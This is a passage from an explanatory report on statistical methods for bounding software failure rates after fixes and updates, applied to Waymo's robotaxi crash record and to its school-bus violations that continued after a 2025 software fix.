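Bishop and Bloomfield argue that the bound is fairly robust in the long run even when some of these assumptions do not hold. If engineers need k failures to find each fault, the bound is k times higher, so a team that needs three failures per fault could claim only a bound of 11 failures per 100,000 hours in the example. This adjustment covers slow diagnosis but not a wrong diagnosis that nobody corrects. AECL's repair of the Therac-25's microswitches left the software faults causing failures at their full rate, however many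 hours the machines ran.

A new fault is bounded in the same way as an old one, except that its exposure starts when engineers introduce it, so there is no bound on the day of the update. This makes little difference in the long run, but it matters a great deal to anyone who must make a decision soon after an update. Suppose the program has run for a million hours, but an update added one fault 10,000 hours ago. That fault alone could add up to 1 / (2.718 × 10,000) failures per hour, or 3.7 per 100,000 hours, which is as much as the bound allows for all 100 original faults together.

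Changing conditions have a similar effect. If the tugs have never worked in snow, they have had no exposure to faults that only snow triggers, so when winter comes there is no operating time to support a bound for those faults. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the failure rate to rise each time software enters a new mode of use, and the bound to hold again once the software has spent long enough in every mode.

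They compared the bound with several sets of real data. In an experiment with three versions of a program with 31 distinct faults between them, most times to failure were longer than the bound predicted. One was much shorter, and came from a fault that engineers had introduced while correcting another. In telephone exchange equipment, the mean time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the predicted minimum. It fell again after long service, apparently because new sites used the equipment in new ways. In two older sets of data, reliability varied widely and was sometimes worse than the bound.

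This is encouraging, but the comparisons were partly made with hindsight. For the telephone equipment and the older data, Bishop and Bloomfield set N at about one and a half times the number of faults already known. A developer making a safety claim has to estimate N without knowing how many faults will turn up. For conventional code, the developer can do this from the code's length, for instance. But if Koopman is right about driving, N is far too large for the bound to be useful. Bishop and Bloomfield themselves consider the extreme case of infinitely many infinitely small faults, where testing and correction would leave the failure rate unchanged.

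### Repairs that only partly work

Reliability planners in the US military use projection models that do not assume perfect repair. These models, described in a handbook on software reliability (CSIAC, 2013), include a fix effectiveness factor, usually written d, which is the fraction by which a fix reduces the rate of a failure type. A fix with d = 1 eliminates the failure type, while one with d = 0.7 leaves it occurring at 30% of its original rate.

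Suppose a system fails 0.020 times an hour in testing. Failure types that the developer has decided not to fix account for 0.002 of this. The other 0.018 comes from types that the developer would fix after seeing them. Types already seen account for 0.014 of that, and types not yet seen for 0.004. If the fixes are 70% effective, the types already seen will still contribute 0.3 × 0.014, or 0.0042. Adding the 0.002 and the 0.004, which the fixes do not affect, gives a rate of 0.0102 failures an hour after the fixes.

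The models usually arrange the same sum differently:

projected rate = unfixed types + (1 − d) × all fixable types + d × types not yet seen

= 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.018 + 0.7 × 0.004 = 0.0102 per hour

This version applies the 70% reduction to every fixable type, then adds back the reduction for types nobody has seen, since nobody has fixed them. It is convenient because testers can measure the overall rate of fixable failures directly, by dividing the number of such failures by the test time.

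With perfect fixes, the projected rate would be 0.006 per hour, or one failure every 167 hours on average, compared with every 98 hours if the fixes are 70% effective and every 50 hours before any fixes. A developer who wrongly assumes perfect fixes would considerably overestimate the improvement. Better fixes cannot bring the rate below 0.006, because that remainder comes from failure types that the developer has chosen to leave or has not found. CSIAC's handbook measures progress in finding fixable types as the share of the fixable failure rate that comes from types already seen, which here is 0.014 / 0.018, or 78%.

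The value of 0.7 is only an illustration, and a developer needs evidence for whatever value it uses. For a common failure type, it can count failures before and after the fix. If there were 20 in 100,000 hours before and six in 100,000 hours after, d is about 0.7. This is much harder for a type that has occurred once in 100,000 hours. Even if that single failure gave the exact rate, showing with 95% confidence that the fix is at least 70% effective would take a million hours without another failure of the type. Developers can therefore measure effectiveness mostly for fixes to frequent failures, and an average taken from those fixes may not apply to the rare failures that dominate later.

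Engineers' own estimates are a poor substitute, as AECL's claims for its microswitch repair showed. The projection formula also has no term for faults introduced by fixes. If a fix removes 0.001 failures an hour of one type but introduces 0.002 of another, its overall effectiveness is negative, although counting only the old type would put it at 100%.

### Estimating the rate of failures that nobody has seen

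The projection needs a figure for the types not yet seen, which was 0.004 in the example. One way to get it is the Good-Turing estimate, which takes its name from the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It uses the number of types that have occurred exactly once:

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen once / all failures seen

The reasoning is close to Bishop and Bloomfield's. A type with rate λ has a probability of λT × e^(−λT) of occurring exactly once in T hours. This is T times λ × e^(−λT), the type's expected contribution to the rate of unseen failures. The same relation holds when all the types are added up, so the expected number of types seen once is T times the expected combined failure rate of the unseen types. A developer can therefore estimate that rate without knowing N by dividing the number of types seen once by T.

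Suppose a fleet records 50 failures in 100,000 hours on one release. Engineers sort them into 16 types, of which ten have occurred once and the other six account for 40 failures. The chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 10/50, or 20%, and new types are appearing at about ten per 100,000 hours. If the engineers repair all 16 types perfectly, the failure rate should fall from 50 to about ten per 100,000 hours. If 45 of the 50 failures had each been the only one of its type, perfect repairs of every observed type would remove only about a tenth of the failure rate.

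A small set of failures from the international standard IEC 61164, reproduced in ReliaSoft's *Test-Find-Test Data Reference Example*, illustrates the second situation. The testers left the faults in place and planned to repair them later. The first nine failures they marked for repair fell into eight types, seven of which had occurred once. The estimated chance that the next such failure would be of a new type was therefore 7/9, or 78%. Nine failures give only a rough estimate, but one this high clearly gave the testers no reason to stop looking.

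The estimate depends on a delay before repairs. If engineers fix each type of fault perfectly after its first failure, no type can occur twice, and the estimate gives a 100% chance that the next failure will be of a new type. That is true, but it doesn't help the developer predict when the failure will occur. A fly-fix-fly programme therefore removes some of the evidence needed to estimate reliability. Leaving a lethal fault in service to collect that evidence would be unacceptable, but a developer could keep the old release running in the background, without control of the vehicle, and count how often it would have repeated each failure.

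The estimate also depends on how engineers group the failures, so it can be wrong if they misdiagnose the causes. If the airport counts a missed person in an orange vest and a missed person in a blue vest as separate types, each type has occurred once and the estimate goes up. If it groups both as "missed a person", the estimate goes down, but one fix is less likely to deal with the whole group.

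A more serious problem is that the formula counts a scraped bumper and a death equally. Suppose three of the fleet's 50 failures injured someone, and each had a different cause, seen only once. The estimated chance that the next failure is of a new type is still 20% overall, but for failures that injure people it is 3/3, or 100%. A developer could report the 20% figure in good faith and still mislead readers. The fleet has had no fatal failures, so for those the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the developer has to use the 3/T rule instead.

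Finally, the estimate describes the conditions in which the failures occurred, and these change even when the software does not. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, followed a large IBM operating system for two years after release and found that the mix of circumstances that triggered its faults changed. A developer who knows how conditions will differ can adjust for the difference. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to do this for failure bounds when tests and real use differ in their mix of demands.

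The adjustment can be large. Suppose that the fleet spent only 1,000 of its 100,000 hours in snow, and that two of the ten types seen once appeared there. The estimated rate of new types is then about 200 per 100,000 hours in snow and eight elsewhere. If the developer moves the fleet to a city where it will spend a fifth of its time in snow, the estimated overall rate rises from ten to about 46 per 100,000 hours, and most of that estimate comes from two failures.

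## Waymo's road miles: can experience with old releases support a new one?

Waymo's robotaxis, which have no human driver on board, had driven 271.3 million miles in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Few safety-critical systems that rely on machine learning have a public record this long. But Waymo changed the software many times over those miles, so the record covers a series of releases, and the next passenger will ride with only the latest one.

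### What the record shows

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about three instead of 58, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, or about 183 instead of 1,024. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The human figures come from police-reported crashes and official mileage in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because a federal study estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This last adjustment favors Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

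The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has checked the comparison by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' own descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

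Waymo puts the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes. But they also left out Waymo's minor incidents, and still found its injury rate in the city to be about 76% lower than the human one. Waymo does much better than human drivers on both benchmarks, and because the benchmarks differ so much, the two results together are better evidence than either alone.

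Teoh and colleagues note several limits to these results. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not make a car "safe". The results also may not hold in cities Waymo enters later. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

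### The fleet's past and the current release

The record is strong evidence that Waymo's fleet has injured far fewer people than human drivers would have. Whether the current release will do as well is a separate question, and Waymo treats it as one. Waymo pools the miles from its releases because dividing them would leave too few in each group, and it points out that researchers do the same when they study automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. It justifies new releases through a safety case, testing each candidate against acceptance criteria before deployment. It then uses the crash data to check that process.

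Pooling miles across releases can hide a bad release almost completely. Suppose the newest release had driven the last four million miles and caused injury crashes as often as a human driver. It would have had about 15 instead of the usual three, but the whole fleet's reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 81%.

The previous edition of Waymo's data, *From the road* (2026), covered more than 220 million miles to the end of March and also gave an 82% reduction in injury crashes. The fleet drove roughly another 51 million miles in the next three months. If the injury-crash rate had doubled in that period, and the human benchmark had stayed about the same, the overall reduction would have fallen to about 79% instead of staying at 82%. So the releases in use that spring were, taken together, probably not much worse than the earlier ones.

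This supports the best argument for applying the old releases' record to a new one, which is about Waymo's process. If a company has replaced its software many times and its crash rate has stayed low, its methods for approving releases probably work. Earlier studies put the crash rates of Waymo and its Google predecessor 55% and 64% below those of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found a 68% difference, which they similarly take as a sign that the company is maintaining its level of safety as the technology develops.

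How strongly this supports the next release depends on how many releases there have been and whether each drove far enough for anyone to notice a problem. Suppose a company has made 20 releases and none was worse than the one before. By the same reasoning as the 3/T rule, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 14% of its releases are bad. It would need 29 good releases in a row to lower that limit to 10%. Total mileage cannot replace the count of releases, because a hundred million miles on one good release is still only one success for the approval process.

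### How far a new release would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock made the best-known calculation of how many miles a self-driving car needs at the RAND Corporation in 2016. They used the method behind the 3/T rule, and Zhao and colleagues describe their calculation and use its figures for comparison. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. Koopman, Kane and Black give a slightly lower figure of 255 million because they use the higher death rate of 2016. Showing that a car is 20% better than human drivers takes about five billion miles, because a difference that small emerges only after dozens of deaths. Waymo's fleet would need about 25 years to drive that far at its present pace.

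The calculation therefore assumes a constant death rate, which is appropriate only if the car never changes. A company that sees a death in testing will probably redesign part of the car, and Zhao and colleagues note that this could make the earlier data obsolete.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to 275 million, but they don't meet Kalra and Paddock's conditions because they span many releases and include a death. A Tucson news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit him. He died in hospital. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but human death rates also include crashes in which a driver was hit from behind, so a fair comparison has to count this one. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.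 Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistical comparison of deaths.

For less severe outcomes, Waymo's fleet is now large enough that the company could restart the count of miles with each release and still gather enough evidence. The table assumes that the whole fleet runs one unchanged release and drives 3.9 million miles a week, about the average for spring 2026.

| Claim about the new release, at 95% confidence | Miles needed without such a crash | Time for the whole fleet |
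| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers | 14 million | under 4 weeks |
| Less than half as many as human drivers | 29 million | about 7 weeks |
| No more than twice Waymo's own average so far | 135 million | about 8 months |
| No more deaths than the national human average | 275 million | about 16 months |

The first two claims need almost no support from old releases, but the last two need it unless Waymo leaves its software unchanged for most of a year or longer. In every row, the evidence arrives only after the whole fleet has been carrying passengers on the new release, which is too late to help decide whether to deploy it.

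### Forecasting from disengagements

Serious crashes are rare, so one option is to study a more common event. When Waymo tested with safety drivers in California, it had to report every disengagement, meaning each time a failure led the driver to take over. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of these reports, which contained 528 disengagements. Unlike Kalra and Paddock's calculation, these models do not assume a constant rate.

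Zhao and colleagues ran eight models and, as Littlewood and Strigini advise, checked how well each had predicted the failures that came next. If a model repeatedly gives an 80% chance that the next disengagement will come within some distance, it should be right about 80% of the time. Most of the models failed this test. Some were consistently too optimistic and others too pessimistic. The researchers then recalibrated them, using each model's past errors to correct its later forecasts. Afterwards the models agreed much better, and the best estimate for the end of the period was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. (Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so the exact distances between disengagements in the analysis were simulated.)

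A forecast like this helps a company plan its tests, for instance by estimating how many disengagements its engineers will have to examine next month. But Zhao and colleagues say that growth models are not suitable for deciding whether a car meets a safety requirement. For that decision, only the prediction made just after the latest change matters, however accurate earlier predictions were. If that change made the car much worse, the model will keep extrapolating the old improvement until the next failure.

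Disengagements are also a poor measure of safety. A company can reduce them by telling its drivers to intervene less. As the software improves, drivers may come to trust it too much and fail to take over when they should. American drivers cover about 92 million miles per death, some 12,000 times the distance between Waymo's disengagements, so a trend in disengagements is very weak evidence about the rate of deaths.

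### Starting from a cautious belief

If miles alone cannot support the claim, an assessor can add knowledge of the design. In Bayesian inference, this knowledge is expressed as a "prior", a distribution that assigns a plausibility to each possible failure rate before the test. But nobody can justify a complete distribution, and Littlewood and Strigini's example of the 1,000-hour test showed how much the result can depend on the prior.

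Conservative Bayesian inference, the approach behind Salako and Muhammad's method, needs only a partial belief. In the example that Zhao and colleagues work through, it goes like this:

1. The assessor states only the belief that the evidence supports. Here the developers aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded.
2. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that will make the final conclusion as unfavourable as possible. For a run without deaths, it puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal, because any safer car would have made the clean run more likely and so gained more credit from it. It puts the other 10% just above the human death rate, where the claim is false but a clean run counts against it as weakly as possible.
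3. The assessor updates this worst prior on the miles driven.

With p for the human death rate per mile, ε for the goal and n for the miles without a death, the update is

odds that the claim is true = prior odds × e^((p − ε)n)

A 90% belief means prior odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The clean miles therefore have to multiply the odds by 19/9:

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

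This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's requirement, but the advantage soon disappears if the starting belief is weaker. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two are calculated with the same formula.

| Belief beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than a human | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million |
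| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence reaches almost exactly the same result as Kalra and Paddock. For one who starts at 90%, most of the final confidence comes from that starting belief, since 69 million miles only halve the 10% doubt. The evidence for the 90% therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as the mileage.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that such evidence could come from a separate safety subsystem that does not use machine learning, such as one that only brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify something that simple by conventional methods. This may be possible for some vehicles, but they concede that nobody has yet shown how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people now want from self-driving cars. The method is easier to use where less is at stake. If an inspection robot is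 allowed to fail once in a thousand miles, a 90% prior belief that it fails no more than once in ten thousand brings the required mileage below a thousand.

### After a failure

A death changes the calculation sharply. The worst prior now puts the 90% at the lowest death rate that the assessor considers possible, because a death is most surprising there and so weakens the belief most. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, on the grounds that tyres and engines will sometimes fail whatever the software does. With that floor, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. With a floor of one in 10¹² miles, the requirement rises to about 920 million. The choice of floor made no difference when there were no deaths, but it now changes the answer by hundreds of millions of miles, and it is hard to see how anybody could measure the floor.

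This applies to a company that attributes the death to bad luck and changes nothing. In a fly-fix-fly programme, the company repairs the fault and must then decide what to do with the record from before the repair. Salako and Muhammad (2025) take up Littlewood and Wright's 1997 proposal to count both the failure and the earlier successes, on the assumption that the fix changed nothing.

Suppose a developer wants to claim a 99% chance that its software will handle the next 46 demands correctly, and starts by regarding every failure probability as equally plausible. It then needs 4,602 demands without a failure. If there is one failure, it needs 9,229 demands, including those before the failure. A developer who fixed a fault after 1,000 demands and restarted the count would need only 5,602 in total. For this claim, restarting the count is always more lenient than keeping the failure in the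 record, although it sounds strict.

In the earlier example of the car that had its first fatal failure after 200 million miles, restarting required more driving than counting the death. The result is different here because the claim is different. The car's developer wanted an upper bound on the failure rate, for which one failure adds 58% to the requirement. Here the developer wants to predict a stretch of future operation, for which one failure doubles the requirement. A cautious regulator could calculate the requirement under both rules and ask for whichever takes longer.

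An assessor who assumes that a fix had no effect is protected if the fix was useless, as AECL's new microswitch logic was, but not if it made the software worse.

Conservative inference requires even more evidence. If the developer in this example states only how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of three ranges, it needs about 47,000 demands with no failures, or 52,000 with one. Salako and Muhammad also show that if an assessor's only stated belief is that the software is probably free of faults, a single failure reduces the worst-case chance of future failure-free operation to zero, and no later run, however long, will raise it. To recover, the assessor needs some other belief, for example that any remaining faults cause failures only very rarely.

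### A release that should be better

Engineers usually believe that a new release is better than the old one, because they wrote it to be an improvement. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe how Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) turned this belief into a statistical argument. The assessor starts with evidence that the new system is no more likely to fail than the one it replaces, then uses conservative inference to work out how far that evidence allows the old system's record to count towards the new one. The same reasoning applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment.

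A simplified calculation with Waymo's figures shows what there is to gain. Three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles support 95% confidence that the fleet's average rate was below 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate. Suppose that the assessor is also 90% confident that the new release is no worse than that average. Either belief could be wrong, so in the worst case the doubts of 5% and 10% add up, and the assessor can be only 85% confident that the new release stays below 0.029. Using this as the starting belief, the new release needs 6.7 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it beats human drivers. Starting from nothing it would need 14 million. (Strictly, the 95% from the old record is a different kind of confidence from a degree of belief, so these figures are only a guide.)

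So the old record cuts the required driving by about half, but it cannot make up for a weak comparison between the releases. If the assessor is only 60% confident that the new release is no worse than the old one, the requirement is about 15 million miles, slightly more than if the old record did not exist. Adding old miles hardly helps, because even if the old release's rate were known exactly, confidence in the new release before it drove could not exceed confidence in the comparison.

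Developers can also easily be wrong in believing that a release is better, as Airbus found with its A320 update L104. The belief that a release is "no worse" has to rest on tests and analysis of the change that would have had a good chance of finding a weakness like L104's. As a rough check, a developer who claims to be 90% sure that a release is no worse should be able to show that no more than about one in ten of its earlier updates turned out worse.

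Zhao and colleagues mention another reason why some evidence might still apply after an update. If a simple safety subsystem prevents nearly all of the accidents, and engineers don't change it, the accident rate may stay roughly constant when the learned software changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a new driving model makes different mistakes. An unchanged monitor that caught 999 out of 1,000 dangerous plans from the old model may catch fewer from the new one.

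### Deploying in stages

A developer needs some confidence in the software before the first car drives without a human, but can gain some of the evidence only from driving. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call their method for handling this "bootstrapping", which Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, summarise as a policy of staged deployment. At each stage, the developer calculates a conservative lower bound on the chance of operating without a failure over a limited period ahead. Early stages are small to limit the risk, and each safe stage supports a stronger forecast for the next.

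Rushby's argument about new aircraft has the same structure, and its arithmetic shows how fast a fleet could grow. Suppose again that analysis gives a 90% chance that a simple safety monitor has no faults. After some failure-free operation, each new stage can be three times as long as all previous operation combined, and the worst-case chance of completing it without a failure will still be about 95%. A monitor with one million failure-free miles could go on to another three million, then 12 million, then 48 million. The main advantage of this schedule over a single decision to deploy is that nobody has to accept a forecast for the next billion miles based on the first million.

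Koopman, Kane and Black's objections to fly-fix-fly arguments also apply here. A developer that updates its software between stages would have to restart its count of miles after each update. If the distribution of failure types has a heavy tail, a small early stage will reveal few of the types that a large stage will. Events that affect every car at once also do more harm in a larger fleet.

Advocates of bootstrapping can partly answer the first objection, because the "no worse" argument allows some evidence to carry over after an update. Salako and Muhammad cite two more recent papers on the same problem, one of which combines evidence from operation before the change with confidence that the software has no faults. These methods meet Koopman, Kane and Black's demand for engineering analysis alongside the mileage, if the analysis is good. The two sides then disagree less about the mathematics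 than about how often a developer of learned software can justify the belief these methods require.

The other objections are harder to answer because expanding a service usually means driving in new conditions. Waymo notes that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271 million miles provide little evidence about driving in snow. Its human benchmark leaves out freeways, and according to the same Tucson news report, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities in May 2026 to fix how its cars handled construction sites. A developer can treat each new kind of road or weather as its own deployment and start small again, but this gives up much of the speed that made the schedule attractive.

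Staging also limits harm even if nobody believes the forecasts, but a smaller stage is less likely to reveal a fault. Suppose a new release has a fault that causes a serious crash once in a million miles. If Waymo first ran it on 1% of the fleet for four weeks, the chance of such a crash would be only about 14%, which is good for the public but means the fault would probably go unnoticed. On 10% of the fleet, the chance would be 79%. A small first stage therefore protects people mainly if the developer also watches for milder, more frequent signs of trouble, such as hard braking or near misses, and knows how they relate to serious crashes.

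### What the logs have to contain

All of these methods start from a list of successes and failures. Salako and Muhammad ask what happens when the list lacks detail. In their example, a monitor watches a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when there was no danger, or by allowing a dangerous movement. In one illustration it makes 50,000 decisions and fails four times, twice in each way. A log that recorded only "four failures" could equally describe four needless interventions or four missed hazards.

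Salako and Muhammad conclude that making pessimistic assumptions about the missing details can be naive, and that coarse data may lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively. Salako and Zhao warn that intuition can mislead too. Once an assessor allows for failures that come in clusters, for instance when driving conditions suddenly change, a test with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than one with a few.

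Even deciding whether the monitor was right can be hard. Engineers can see what happened after it allowed a movement, but when it made the car brake, they cannot observe what would have happened otherwise, and a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. They have to simulate the alternative, including how other drivers would have reacted, so part of the "operational" evidence comes from a model.

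Waymo's public data are unusually detailed for the industry, and Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers because no other company published the mileage they needed. But Waymo reports its miles by place, not by software release, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for each release or check how often a new release was worse than the one before. Salako and Muhammad's example log records the software version and driving conditions with every decision. If Waymo published its mileage by release as well as by city, independent researchers could begin to test the "no worse" belief against Waymo's history.

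## Waymo and school buses: failures that continued after the fix

A software update in September 2025 made Waymo's robotaxis drive past stopped school buses more often. Waymo found a cause, changed the software within weeks and announced that its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers. The cars continued to pass stopped school buses, and a year later the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to examine whether the fix had worked.

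Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The stop arm is a hinged sign on the side of the bus, and it means that children may be crossing the road.

### How an update made cars move off

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, gives the fullest account of the cause. Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then made the car drive on to clear the way while the bus was still signalling.

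Waymo says the older feature had never caused this problem before, so a test of that feature alone might have found nothing wrong. To find the problem in advance, Waymo would have needed a change-impact analysis that traced how the new predictions affected the older feature.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first case it knows of came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo found this through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a traffic citation. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such cases identified the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule, validated it, and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

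NHTSA had meanwhile opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. The agency thought there had probably been earlier cases, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

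On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall was only the formal record of the November fix, which every affected car already had. Some news reports describe violations that continued after both "the November update" and "the December recall", but these were the same repair.

This was a much better diagnosis than AECL had for the Therac-25. The rise in violations followed the release, and Waymo could describe how the software produced it. Waymo does not report the strongest test, which would be to restore the old prediction method and see whether the behaviour stopped, or explain what its validation involved. The November release also contained other changes to how cars behave around school buses, so a later fall in violations would not by itself show which change was responsible.

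### Austin after the fix

Most of the public evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the camera company's staff review the footage and pass on likely offences to the district's police, who mail a citation to the vehicle's owner if they agree.

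The cameras recorded Waymo cars passing school buses 19 times between the first day of classes on 19 August and 14 November, according to Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025). The district's lawyers complained that five of these incidents happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. The five incidents are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and the cars involved may not have had it yet.

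The later violations are harder to dismiss. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports a 20th citation by 1 December. FOX 7 Austin lists four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24.

Before the fix, the district recorded about 1.5 violations a week. There were about five and a half school weeks between 17 November and the middle of January, allowing for a week off at Thanksgiving and two at Christmas. If the fix had made no difference, the district should have recorded about eight violations in that time. It recorded five, but even with no improvement, a count that low would happen by chance about one time in six.

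The fix may have fully removed the cause Waymo found while other causes remained. Waymo linked only 12 citations to that cause, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations either had other causes or were ones Waymo had failed to connect to it. If those other causes continued at their old rate, Austin should have recorded about three violations after the fix, with about a one-in-five chance of five or more. The Austin count is therefore about as consistent with a useless fix as with one that fully removed one of several causes. A further incident on 14 January does not distinguish between these explanations.

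In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot for tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, as saying "another two or three violations" followed the tests. The session lasted four hours with two cars, so it could not have shown that the problem was gone. If a car wrongly passes one bus in a thousand, a hundred trial runs have only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. A parking lot also lacks the traffic that might lead the software to calculate that the car is in the way. The session was better suited to collecting data, and Waymo said it had recorded "various light patterns and conditions".

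### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The NTSB, which is also investigating the JetBlue upset, opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. It cannot order companies to make changes, but Lung and Carlson (2026) note in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that transport companies typically adopt its recommendations.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the violation on 12 January. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped on a four-lane road in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

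The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the company's cars from a distance. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger cars. Nobody was hurt.

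If the preliminary account is right, the November fix could not have prevented this. Waymo had changed the software so that waiting for a signalling bus took priority over clearing the way for other vehicles. That rule has no effect when the software is treating the bus as not signalling. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave the wrong answer or determined a probable cause. The assistant may have been careless, or may have had a poor view of the lights.

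Even a small error rate matters because the fleet meets so many buses. Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If the cars sent 1,000 questions like this one every week and assistants got one in 500 wrong, two cars a week would drive past a signalling bus with no fault in the driving software. Waymo could ask a second assistant before a car passes any bus, but this would help much less if both assistants saw the same unclear picture.

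The fix may also have made such errors more frequent. A car that used to drive on by itself would now stay where it was, and if it asked for help, an assistant could give the wrong answer. There is no public evidence that this happened, but because a fix could have this effect, engineers cannot always subtract one cause's share of the failures and assume that the rest will stay the same.

### The recall query

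On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a manufacturer's remedy was adequate. In this one, NHTSA will also look for the causes of the incidents that came after the fix. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying it opened the query because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date of 17 November 2025.

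*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on a full reading of the filing, reports that the query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. According to the post, NHTSA lists eight citations from Austin but keeps confidential both the total number of incidents and the number that came from Waymo.

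Given the public counts, it is surprising that most of NHTSA's cases came after the fix. Austin and Atlanta had recorded a total of 25 violations by 17 November. By late January, Austin had recorded five or six more and Atlanta three more. So NHTSA has either left out many of the autumn cases or counted many later, unpublished ones. The later ones could come from other cities, from the spring, or from Waymo's own monitoring, which found the first case in September.

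Knowing that "a majority" of the violations came after the fix also tells us little about how well it worked, because the fleet drove much farther after the fix than before. From mid-September to 17 November, Waymo's cars covered about 18 million miles, at two million a week. By spring they were averaging 3.9 million a week. In the school weeks from the fix to the end of May, they may have driven about 70 million miles, or four times as far. Over that distance, even if the fix had cut violations per mile by 70%, there would still have been 1.2 times as many violations after it as before.

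Such a fix would have prevented many violations, but it would still have been an inadequate recall remedy if the remaining 30% came from the same defect. To decide whether they did, NHTSA has to know why the later cars failed to wait.

### One behaviour, several causes

The later violations have three main possible explanations. Waymo may have diagnosed the wrong cause, it may have found the right cause but not fully removed it, or the cars may have passed buses for several reasons and Waymo fixed only one of them. The recorded data from the incidents should differ depending on which explanation is correct.

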